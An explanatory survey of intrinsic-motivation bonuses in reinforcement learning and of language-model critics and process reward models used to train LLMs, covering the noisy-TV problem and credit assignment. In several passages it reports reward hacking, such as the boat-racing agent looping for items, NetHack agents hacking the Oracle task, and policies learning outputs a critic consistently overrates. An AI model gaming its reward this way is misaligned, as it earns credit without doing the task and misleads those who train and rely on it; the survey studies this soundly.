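# Failure modes of intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning and in language model training guided by a critic

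## Background: why learning agents are given extra rewards

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Often the reward for the task comes so rarely that the program has little to learn from, so since the 1990s researchers have added rewards of their own design. They call these intrinsic rewards, or bonuses, to distinguish them from the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task. A game-playing program might receive a bonus for entering a room it has never seen. In language model training, a second language model can score each part of a text as well as the whole, and the scores serve as bonuses. Programs trained with bonuses have solved problems that programs trained without them could not, but some have learned to collect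 the bonus and neglect the task.

### States, actions and returns

*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives the standard definitions. The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. In current practice, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game.

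Training aims to maximize the return, the total reward still to come, in which later rewards may count for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ ranges from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where all later rewards count in full. Even values just below 1 greatly reduce the weight of distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 350 steps ahead counts for about 3 percent of its undiscounted value.

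Agents have trouble learning when rewards are rare. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) places an agent in a map of the video game Doom, with nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent can move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It earns +1 if it finds a vest and zero otherwise, and the episode ends at the vest or after 2,100 steps. The shortest route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. An agent that begins with random actions will almost never complete that route by luck, and until it does, every episode earns zero, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

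An agent that reaches the vest faces a different difficulty, which is learning which of its actions got it there. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose the agent took 2,000 steps, most of them spent bumping into walls, and only a handful of turns mattered. The single +1 arrives at the end and doesn't show which turns those were. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes how a delayed reward only weakly affects the distant states that came before it, even when those states were essential. Learning algorithms have to pass the reward back along the whole sequence, which is slow when the sequence is long. A dense reward, one that arrives at many points within the episode, would ease both difficulties, but someone has to supply it.

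### Three kinds of bonus

The usual way to supply it is to add a weighted bonus to the task reward at every step:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight of r_int relative to r_ext. In the Doom task, r_ext is zero at nearly every step, so r_int guides almost all of the early training, whatever the value of β. β matters more once the agent starts finding the vest, because the two rewards can then favor different actions.

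Count-based bonuses pay for going where the agent has rarely been. The agent keeps a tally N of its visits to each state and receives a bonus proportional to 1/√N: 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth, 1/10 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an estimate shrinks at that rate as observations accumulate. Tallies break down when the state is a screen image, because hardly any image comes up twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore derived a "pseudo-count" from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens before it. They compare the probability ρ of a screen with its probability ρ′ after the model has seen that screen once more:

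N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting of a state raises the model's probability for it from 1 percent to 2 percent, the pseudo-count is about 1. If the probability rises only to 1.01 percent, the pseudo-count is about 99, because the sighting barely changed the model. Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of trap-filled rooms where most published agents had averaged close to zero points. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms consistently.

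Another family of bonuses, usually known as curiosity, rewards prediction error. Pathak and colleagues train a forward model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the agent's bonus is the model's squared error. The forward model keeps training on whatever the agent experiences, so its error shrinks in familiar places and the bonus shrinks with it. The model predicts learned features of the screen instead of raw pixels. These features come from another network, trained to infer which action led from one state to the next, so they tend to leave out movement that the agent cannot influence. With this bonus as its only reward, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. But the error is also high wherever the environment's dynamics are complex, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes. This can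 lead to the noisy-TV problem, where an agent stays in front of a screen of static.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation, which also rewards prediction error but does not involve predicting the future. It uses two networks. The target network has random parameters that never change. The predictor network trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent has met, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor can learn it only by seeing similar observations. To check that the error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of the digit rose. In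 this test, ordinary gradient training did not generalize so well that the predictor copied the target on every possible input, which would have removed the bonus for new states too. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on the game score plus this bonus, rescaled to keep its size steady, often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

All three bonuses should shrink as the agent gets to know its surroundings, because a bonus that stayed high in one place would keep the agent there. Once the bonus is near zero everywhere, r is close to r_ext, and a policy that maximizes one will do well on the other. But the bonus also fades for behavior that is still useful. When Burda and colleagues trained an agent on the bonus alone, it picked up keys and other objects while doing so was new, then lost the incentive once it became repetitive, and its game score suffered. Yuan considers this fading a defect of both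 count-based and prediction-error bonuses, because they stop giving the agent a reason to explore.

### Exploration bonuses and shaping rewards

Counts, curiosity and random network distillation are all exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for finding something new regardless of where the goal lies. In the Doom map, a count bonus is as large for a new dead end as for the corridor that leads to the vest. A shaping reward is given for progress toward the goal. It might be a small amount for every step nearer the vest, or a single larger amount for reaching the right corridor. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to build shaping rewards from distance to the goal and from subgoals. It traces some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that are not potential-based, meaning that they do not equal the change in some score of the state.

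The designer of a shaping reward must already know something about what progress looks like, whereas an exploration bonus based on visit counts requires no such knowledge. An exploration bonus also depends on the agent's history and fades as that history grows, while a shaping reward is ordinarily a fixed function of what the agent does and stays the same however often the agent repeats the behavior.

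A language model critic, which is a language model that scores parts of the policy's output, provides a reward much closer to shaping. In *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They had GPT-3.5 mark the positive and negative passages in each continuation, and gave every token +1 in a positive passage and −1 in a negative one. They then multiplied these scores by 0.2 and added them to the task reward. The critic's parameters stayed frozen throughout, and its scores did not depend on how often the policy had written the same thing before, so repetition did not shrink the bonus.

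Cao and colleagues nonetheless call these scores intrinsic rewards because they do not come from the environment. The older psychological usage is narrower. Under the definition that Aubret and colleagues adopt, a reward is intrinsic only if it depends on comparing pieces of information regardless of what they mean. A score for how positive a sentence sounds would not qualify. The broad usage puts two kinds of bonus with quite different properties under one name, which makes it easy to assume that a safeguard built into one also exists in the other.

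The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several exploration bonuses for language models that adapt prediction error, random network distillation and pseudo-counts to text. One of them, MERCI, estimates pseudo-counts for whole reasoning texts and penalizes repetition. Yang, Jiang and colleagues leave open whether such signals capture meaningful novelty in a chain of reasoning, and they found no work that compares the methods on a shared benchmark.

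### Text generation as a decision process

Writing text can be described in the same terms as walking through a maze. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the policy is the language model. The action is the next token (a word or fragment of a word) or, in coarser treatments, a whole reasoning step. The episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. When the model only writes, the transitions are deterministic because each chosen token is added to the end of the text, and all the randomness is in the policy's choice. A model that browses the web or runs code also receives responses from outside, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats those transitions as random.

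The task reward is typically a single score at the end. In mathematics and programming, it is often a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the output against a known answer or a set of tests. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor γ to 1. With a single final reward and no discounting, the return is the same at every token.

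That number applies to a great deal of text. Zhang puts typical outputs at about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over dozens of rounds routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In these long runs, a wrong tool call in the third round receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

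Successes also become harder to find as solutions get longer. If each step is right 95 percent of the time, and no later step can repair an error, a 50-step solution succeeds about 8 percent of the time and a 200-step solution about once in 28,500 attempts. Real models do correct themselves, so their success rate falls more slowly than this. But on a hard enough task, a pretrained model still faces the same problem as the Doom agent.

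### How training uses the reward

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradient methods. The policy produces a batch of outputs, and each output receives its reward. Training then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage, written Â, and the direction of each update is an average over the batch:

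average of [ ∇ log π(a|s) · Â ]

The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make action *a* more likely in state *s*. The advantage determines whether training makes that change or its reverse, and how strongly.

Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the expected return. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value network, to predict the return from each state and uses its predictions to compute the advantage. PPO also clips the objective, so that once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion in the favoured direction, commonly 20 percent, moving it further does not improve the objective.

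*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the value network, typically a model about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each question, 64 in the original experiments, and computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

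For example, suppose a model gives four answers to a question, and the one correct answer earns a reward of 1 while the other three earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every token of the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and every token of the others gets about −0.6. A false start in the correct answer therefore gets the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. If all four answers are wrong, all the advantages are zero and the task reward contributes nothing to the update.

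Zhang calls this uniform credit a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter outputs. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) report that a sparse final reward makes learning unstable and inefficient on long tasks. They propose a better value function that uses privileged information in its prompt to estimate an advantage for each token. This divides up the task reward more finely without changing the training goal. An added bonus also gives finer feedback, but the policy is trained to maximize the bonus along with the task reward, so the bonus can change which policy is optimal.

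### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high reward through behaviour that does not serve the goal the reward was meant to measure. In the standard example, retold by Yang and colleagues, the designers of a boat-racing game rewarded an agent both for collecting items and for winning the race. The agent circled a small area, picking up the same items again and again, and never finished. Its policy was a good solution to the problem as the reward defined it. Yang and colleagues argue that every added shaping reward gives a policy another way to earn reward without reaching the goal, so sparse rewards are harder to hack.

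## How a language model critic supplies step-by-step rewards

Cao and colleagues brought intrinsic reward into text generation in 2024. They define the agent as a policy that writes text together with a language model critic that comments on each part of it. Because the critic is part of the agent, its comments count as intrinsic. The method, called RELC (short for "Rewards from Language model Critique"), was presented at EMNLP 2024 under a different title from the preprint's. Besides the film-review task, Cao and colleagues tried it on continuing web text without toxic language and on summarizing Reddit posts.

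### From comments to numbers

In the film-review task, the policy receives the first 4 to 10 tokens of a review and adds 15 to 20 more. A separate classifier scores the result for positive sentiment, and that score is the task reward. GPT-3.5 then reads the same text with a prompt that describes the job, gives three worked examples and asks for the shortest spans that carry positive or negative sentiment. One of the examples is a sentence about a dull book, where the correct marks are "didn't enjoy" and "quite boring". Each marked token earns its +1 or −1, and the reward at token t is

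r_t = α₁·r_ext,t + α₂·r_int,t

The extrinsic part of the reward is zero until the last token, when the policy receives the classifier's score. PPO trains the policy to maximize the undiscounted sum of r_t over the text.

Suppose the classifier gives a continuation −2, and GPT-3.5 marks three tokens as negative and one as positive. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.2, the bonuses add up to −0.4 and the return is −2.4. Without the bonuses, the whole −2 would arrive at the end, and the value network would have to learn which words caused it. The bonuses barely change the total, but they also give each of the three negative tokens an immediate penalty of 0.2.

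Cao and colleagues kept α₁ at 1 throughout. They describe α₂ as 0.2 for film reviews, 0.5 for toxicity and 0.1 for summaries, although their appendix lists 0.2 for all three. Even small weights can add up, because the bonus applies to every marked token and the task reward arrives only once. For toxicity, the task reward runs from 0 to 1, so at a weight of 0.5, two marked tokens lower the total reward by as much as the difference in task reward between the worst and best possible texts.

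The prompts also differ in how a policy could exploit them. For film reviews, GPT-3.5 marks both good and bad spans, so a policy can raise its total reward by writing more praise, up to the 20-token limit. For toxicity and summaries, GPT-3.5 is prompted to mark only faults, so extra text cannot raise the total, and any text without a marked fault receives the maximum of zero.

The summarization prompt also includes the task reward, rescaled to a score out of ten, and an instruction to mark fewer segments the higher the score is. Cao and colleagues wanted the comments to agree with the task reward because they regard it as the real measure of performance and the bonus only as help with learning. The prompts for film reviews and toxicity do not include this score.

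### Results, and a test with random marks

Cao and colleagues ran two versions of the method. In the first, the policy was GPT-2 Large, a small and by then old model, and the critic was the much stronger GPT-3.5. In the second, the policy and the critic were both copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The critic copy was frozen while the policy copy learned.

For toxicity, Cao and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. The share was 52 percent for GPT-2 Large before training, 4.4 percent after PPO on the task reward alone, and 0.7 percent with RELC. Two things weaken this comparison. The PPO figure comes from another group's training run, published earlier. Google's Perspective API also supplied the task reward and measured toxicity in the test, so the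 result shows that the bonuses helped the policy maximize its task reward, but is weaker evidence of how a human reader would judge the text.

The comparison is cleaner in the version where Llama 2 criticizes itself, with 12.5 percent for PPO and 3.7 percent for RELC. When Cao and colleagues just told Llama 2 to avoid toxic language and showed it examples, the figure was above 30 percent. Llama 2 could therefore mark harmful text well enough to be useful for training, even though it often failed to write harmless text when asked.

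The sentiment results are better evidence that the effect extends beyond the training signal, because the test used a different classifier and took its prompts from general web text rather than film reviews. Given negative prompts, RELC produced positive continuations 59 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for PPO. On neutral prompts, where PPO already reached 94 percent, the gain was under two percentage points. RELC's texts were also slightly more fluent, as measured by how well a larger GPT-2 model predicted them. In summarization, five human raters compared 200 outputs and preferred RELC's for coverage, coherence and factual accuracy, though one of the two automatic scores rose and the other fell.

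In the toxicity task, the language model critic's rewards improved learning because they fell on the right words, not just because they were more frequent. Cao and colleagues tested this by keeping a running estimate of the share of tokens the critic marked and giving bonuses to random tokens at the same rate. The random bonuses did not improve learning. In the same task, training on the critic's marks alone, without any task reward, beat training on the task reward alone. RELC also kept its advantage when its extra computation was counted. With Llama 2, it was ahead of PPO after the same number of arithmetic operations.

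Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the language model critic stays fixed while the policy improves, even though better text is harder to criticize. They suggest training both, but did not try it. They also note that the language model critic cannot be very small, or its comments will be of little use.

### Process reward models

In mathematical reasoning, the natural unit is a step of the solution, often a line or a short paragraph. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model estimates whether the whole solution is correct. Most process reward models output a number. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built theirs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They replaced its last layer, which normally outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single score. They first trained only the new layer, then the whole network.

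Such a model learns what to score from its labels. Cheng and colleagues used PRM800K, about 800,000 human judgments on whether individual steps are correct. Labels like these are expensive to collect, and PRM800K covers only about 12,000 problems.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labeled steps automatically. They cut a solution off after a given step, had another model finish it eight times, and labeled the step correct if any attempt reached the known answer. This test is generous because it checks whether success is still possible after the step, not whether the step helped. A line that only restates the problem will usually pass, because the other model can solve the problem just as well after reading it.

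*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trains three variants of generative process reward models, which write their judgments as text. The first writes only a final yes or no on the solution, so it is an outcome reward model. The second labels every step "correct" or "incorrect" before giving the final verdict. The third, PRM-CoT, also writes a reason before each step's label. All three learn by next-token prediction on examples of verification.

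The examples came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which checked each solution 16 times. Rahman and colleagues took a majority vote on each step and kept one written verification that matched the vote on every step. This did not require the correct answer to the problem. When they also showed the checking model the correct answer, the resulting labels were slightly worse for training. They think the answer distracted the model from the reasoning, so it passed flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and failed sound steps when it was wrong.

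Like a generative process reward model, RELC produces comments as text, but Cao and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model for them without training it for this task. RELC also marks spans after reading the complete output, whereas Cheng and colleagues' model scores text from left to right, so its score for a step doesn't depend on what follows.

### Language model judgments as bonuses for game agents

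Other researchers have used language models to reward agents that do not write text at all. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, where an episode can last tens of thousands of steps. NetHack shows a short message on 10 to 20 percent of its screens, such as a report that the player has killed a monster or bumped into a wall. Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of these messages to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and asked which was the better sign of progress, or whether neither was. They then trained a small network r_φ to assign each message a score that reproduces the preferences:

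P(a preferred to b) = e^{r_φ(a)} / (e^{r_φ(a)} + e^{r_φ(b)})

Two messages with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a message that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73 percent chance. During training the agent needs only the small network, which is fast enough to score every screen.

An agent trained only on this bonus earned a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score itself. Agents trained on both the bonus and the task reward found the Oracle, a character hidden deep in the dungeon, in about 30 percent of attempts, although they can also complete this task by reward hacking.

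Motif needs a large collection of messages before training starts. Klissarov and colleagues gathered theirs from agents already trained on the game score for up to a billion steps, which is awkward for a method meant to help where no frequent reward exists. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. In their system, ONI, a language model labels messages while the agent plays, without making the agent wait. The language model labeled about 810,000 messages over 2 billion steps, or roughly one every 2,500 steps.

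Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the labels into a bonus:

- Retrieval stores each message in a table with a label of 1 for "helpful" or 0 for "unhelpful". The agent receives the stored label, or 0 if the message has none yet.
- Classification trains a small network to predict the label, so that messages similar to labeled ones also earn a bonus. The bonus is 1 if the predicted probability of "helpful" is above one half.
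- Ranking asks for preferences between pairs of messages, as in Motif, and learns a continuous score.

In the three tasks where the game gives a reward only at the goal, agents without a bonus failed completely. The classification version matched Motif in every task except finding the Oracle, where it still did well. Retrieval did almost as well, probably because NetHack often repeats the same helpful messages in its early levels. But when Zheng and colleagues discarded 99 percent of the labels, retrieval did much worse but classification did not. Ranking brought no clear gain, even though it is the only one of the three that can distinguish a few gold coins from a rare treasure.

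The bonus also reflects the instructions in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues asked for an agent that collects gold and avoids fighting, then for one that does the opposite, and each trained agent behaved as requested. A simpler bonus, based on the similarity between the words of the message and those of the goal, produced nearly identical agents for both goals because the two goal descriptions share most of their words.

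Both Motif and ONI add something that RELC lacks. They divide the bonus by a power of N, the number of times the message has already appeared in the current episode:

bonus = r_int / N^z

Zheng and colleagues set z to 3, so a message worth 1 at first is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Even if an agent triggered the same message forever, the bonuses would add up to only about 1.2. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the division pushes the agent toward varied outcomes and keeps it from fixating on objects it cannot use. When Zheng and colleagues removed the division from the word-similarity bonus, success fell to zero in all three tasks where they tested this change.

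### Forms in use by 2026

According to Rahman and colleagues, research on process rewards has moved from models that output scores toward models that write judgments. The older type is still used. PRIME, for example, learns to give detailed scores from labels on final answers alone, so it needs known answers but no step labels. RL-Tango also needs known answers, but it trains a generative verifier together with the policy, whereas RELC keeps its verifier fixed.

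Other methods have no separate scorer and take the reward from the policy's own outputs, for instance from how often its answers agree. Rahman and colleagues instead use extra computation to check solutions before training begins, then keep the resulting process reward model frozen.

### Three experiments on mathematical reasoning

Much of the evidence on how policies respond to step-by-step scores comes from the experiments by Gao and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues. Cheng's group calls its method PURE. All three groups train Qwen models on mathematics problems, but they get the scores from different sources and combine them differently.

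| | Gao and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues (PURE) | Rahman and colleagues (ScalePRM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct for comparing rewards; six Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters for the main runs | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after supervised training on 113,000 problems with tagged steps |
| Scorer | Process reward model with numerical output, built on the same model as the policy | Process reward model with numerical output, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Generative process reward model, built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
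| Labels for the scorer | Automatic: eight attempts to finish the solution from each step | Human: PRM800K | Automatic: majority vote over 16 written verifications |
| Training problems | Questions and answers from MathInstruct | About 8,000 problems from MATH, difficulty levels 3 to 5 | 17,000 problems from Skywork-OR1 |
| Algorithm | PPO, 8 solutions per problem | Policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO), 8 solutions per problem | GRPO, 16 solutions per problem |
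| Reward for a solution | 5 × correctness + sum of step scores | Correctness, where used, + sum or approximate minimum of step scores | Final verdict, alone or combined with step verdicts |

All three also subtract a KL penalty when the policy's probabilities drift from those of a reference model, normally the policy as it was before training. The penalty's weight is 0.1 in Gao and colleagues' experiment and 0.001 in the other two, but these weights aren't directly comparable because the rewards have different scales.

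Gao and colleagues give a correct final answer a verifiable reward of 1, multiply that reward by 5, and add the score of every step with a weight of 1. A step can score at most 1, so five steps with top scores add as much reward as a correct final answer. They start with this sum and compare it with several modified versions and with an outcome reward model.

Cheng and colleagues run each policy with step scores only, with verifiable rewards only, and with a mixture. In the mixture, they supply the correct answer for one problem in ten, about 800 in all, and the other problems have only step scores. Their leave-one-out baseline resembles the group average in GRPO, except that it compares each solution with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. They also compare two ways of combining the step scores r₁ to r_n. One is the ordinary sum. The other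 first replaces each score with a weighted version:

r_i* = r_i · e^{−r_i/T} / (e^{−r_1/T} + … + e^{−r_n/T})

With T set to 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.3, the weighted scores add up to almost exactly −0.3, while the ordinary sum is 1.4.

Rahman and colleagues test four formulas. Here y is the process reward model's final verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no), n is the number of steps, and k is the number of steps the model marks as correct. The process-aware reward is y, and the step-augmented reward is 0.4·k/n + 0.6·y. Both are zero if the solution breaks a format rule, for example by giving two final answers or any text after the answer.

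The remaining two formulas modify the advantage. Selective advantage starts from the process-aware reward and sets the advantage to zero wherever it conflicts with the verdict on the step, so a correct step in a failed solution receives no penalty and an incorrect step in a successful one receives no credit. Global step-reward weights the process-aware advantage at 80 percent and a step-level advantage at 20 percent. To compute the step-level advantage, Rahman and colleagues give each step +1/n or −1/n, normalize these values across all steps of all 16 solutions, and add them up from the current step to the end.

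None of the four formulas uses the correct answer, which appears only in a comparison run. The language model critic therefore supplies the entire reward, as it does in Cheng and colleagues' runs with step scores only. Only Gao and colleagues always use a verifiable reward alongside the step scores, so their method is the closest match to a bonus in the original sense. The process-aware reward is one number per solution, so it isn't dense either. The step judgments affect it only because the process reward model generates them before its verdict.

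### When a failure carries over

A failure known from exploration bonuses carries over to text generation if its cause is also present when a language model critic gives the bonus. For example, an agent that stays in front of a screen of static looks like a language model that writes the same sentence again and again, but the failure is the same only if whatever rewards the agent for staying also rewards the language model for repeating itself. Four properties of language model critics help determine whether it does.

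The critic's rewards depend on judged quality instead of novelty, so GPT-3.5 in RELC doesn't reward a text merely for being unusual. A failure that comes from rewarding novelty could occur here only through some other cause. But the designer has to state what counts as good, in a prompt or through labels, and the policy will follow that statement even where it is badly worded.

Across training, the bonus does not shrink with repetition unless the designer adds a way to reduce it. Within a single text, a process reward model could score a repeated step lower because its input includes the earlier steps, but it will do so only if it has learned in training that repetition is a fault. Motif and ONI divide the bonus by the number of times a message has appeared, which is harder to do with free text. NetHack builds its messages from a limited stock, and Zheng and colleagues counted about 70,000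 different ones in one run. A language model can reword a sentence endlessly, and each new wording would start with a count of one.

A language model critic can also be wrong. A visit count is accurate even when it is a poor guide to the goal, but a critic's score for a reasoning step is an estimate, and the critic may be unable to judge the step correctly. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first incorrect step in an expert-annotated solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, with a maximum of 100. Rahman and colleagues report 67.5 for their best process reward model and 61.9 for GPT-4o, and Cheng and colleagues report 57.5 for theirs. Random errors tend to average out over many samples, but consistent errors do not, so training raises the probability of steps that the critic consistently overrates.

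Finally, when a model only writes, the next state is certain, so the environment contains no equivalent of a screen of static. A generative process reward model can introduce randomness because it may judge the same step differently on two readings, which is why Rahman and colleagues took votes. This makes the reward noisy but does not make the next state less predictable.

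## Attraction to noise and to the scorer's mistakes

A bonus for prediction error is meant to fade as the forward model learns. But the error stays high when the agent faces a screen of random static, however long the model trains. The model can learn that static comes next but not which pixels will be lit.

Suppose the screen has 200 pixels, and each is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the distance between the predicted picture and the real one is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The distance is the same on the millionth visit, when the bonus elsewhere has shrunk to almost nothing. A policy that maximizes the total bonus will therefore keep the agent in front of the screen, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

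*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* explains the general rule behind the example. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened next, then even with a perfect model, the average bonus equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is. So the agent will seek out the most random transitions it can reach.

### A television in a maze

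*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* saw no such effect in its video games, so it used an environment designed to produce it. The environment was a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while those with one typically learned to reach it every time. The study then added a TV to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the TV to a random channel.

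The TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs. These agents also received the task reward, which may explain why they recovered. Predicting learned features instead of pixels did not prevent the slowdown. Those features tend to leave out whatever the agent cannot influence, but here the agent changed the channel itself, so the picture carried information about its action.

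This can also happen in a deterministic environment, because a forward model that is too small, or that cannot observe part of the state, will keep making errors that more experience does not reduce.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for improvement in its model's predictions. Predictions of static don't improve, so static should produce no reward. Improvement is hard to measure when the errors are noisy, and two recent methods measure it by training a second network to estimate errors.

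In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) update the forward model at regular intervals and train a second network to predict the previous version's expected error for each observation and action. The bonus is this expected error minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches static, the old and new models do equally badly on average, so the bonus averages about zero.

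They tested this in MountainCar, a simple control task, by adding an action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Their agent visited 76.5 percent of the possible states without the noisy action and 67.0 percent with it, a relative drop of 12.4 percent. The six other methods had relative drops of between 33 and 86 percent. Curiosity with learned features dropped the most, from 90.9 percent of states to 12.8 percent. The new method was more robust to noise, but four of the six alternatives explored more than it did when there was no noise.

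Hou and colleagues also changed several Atari games so that a random photograph replaced the screen when the agent stood idle. In Space Invaders, this change reduced their agent's score by 3.9 percent, while the method that had scored highest on the unmodified game lost its entire score.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a different quantity, the total improvement in the forward model's predictions for everything the agent has visited so far. Computing that after every update would mean testing the model on the whole history again and again. But without discounting, the sum simplifies. Each visited transition contributes its error before an update minus its error after it, then the same for the next update, and the intermediate terms cancel. What remains is

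bonus = error now − error at the end of training

The second term is unknown during training, so a network estimates it from the errors that remain after each update. (This network is the "critic" of the title, not a language model critic.) The network's mistakes tend to correct themselves. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus there stays high, the agent keeps returning, and each return supplies data that raise the estimate.

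Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always show the same 200-pixel picture, and the other half show a new random picture on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the forward model's remaining error on the fixed half, averaged over five runs:

| Bonus | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the picture | 6.84 |
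| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Improvement after a single update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level supplied | 1.74 |

Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls, so an agent wanders into the useful half by chance. Even so, the one-update form of Schmidhuber's improvement bonus surprisingly did worse than no bonus. A single before-and-after comparison is a very noisy measurement. Relatedly, Hou and colleagues prove that comparing with one earlier model can give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something, and they avoid this by comparing with an average.

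The two results for random network distillation matter for language models. The method worked well when its input was the cell's position, but it failed almost as badly as plain prediction error when its input was the picture, because every random picture is new.

The evidence for Curiosity-Critic comes only from this grid. The learning-progress method is supported by more evidence, including results on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

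### Random and systematic scoring errors

A language model critic rewards judged quality rather than novelty, so it does not create the noisy-TV problem, and no bonus for learning progress is needed to fix it. But the critic's scores contain errors, and the effect of these errors on training depends on whether they change when the critic rereads the same text.

Random error that is drawn afresh for each score and averages zero slows learning but does not pull the policy toward anything. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one kind of reasoning step deserves a score of 0.6 and another deserves 0.5. If each is scored once, the worse step gets the higher score about 44 percent of the time. If each is scored 1,000 times, the averages differ by 0.10, give or take 0.02, and the better step almost certainly has the higher average.

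Now suppose a scorer has no random error but always gives top marks to one worthless reply, which the policy writes once in 1,000 outputs. Cheng and colleagues sample eight solutions to each of 64 problems, or 512 outputs per training step. With that many samples, the reply has a 40 percent chance of appearing in any one step and a 99.4 percent chance of appearing within ten. Whenever it appears, it outscores the honest attempts beside it, so training makes the policy write it more often. Drawing more samples makes the policy more likely to find the fixed error, even though it averages out random error.

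Rahman and colleagues tested the extreme case of random error by rewarding solutions according to a coin toss. The policy's average accuracy on three benchmarks stayed at its starting level of 29.67 percent, compared with 41.13 percent when it was trained with their best scorer. Cao and colleagues' random bonuses also brought no improvement, and in both experiments noise alone gave the policy nothing to exploit.

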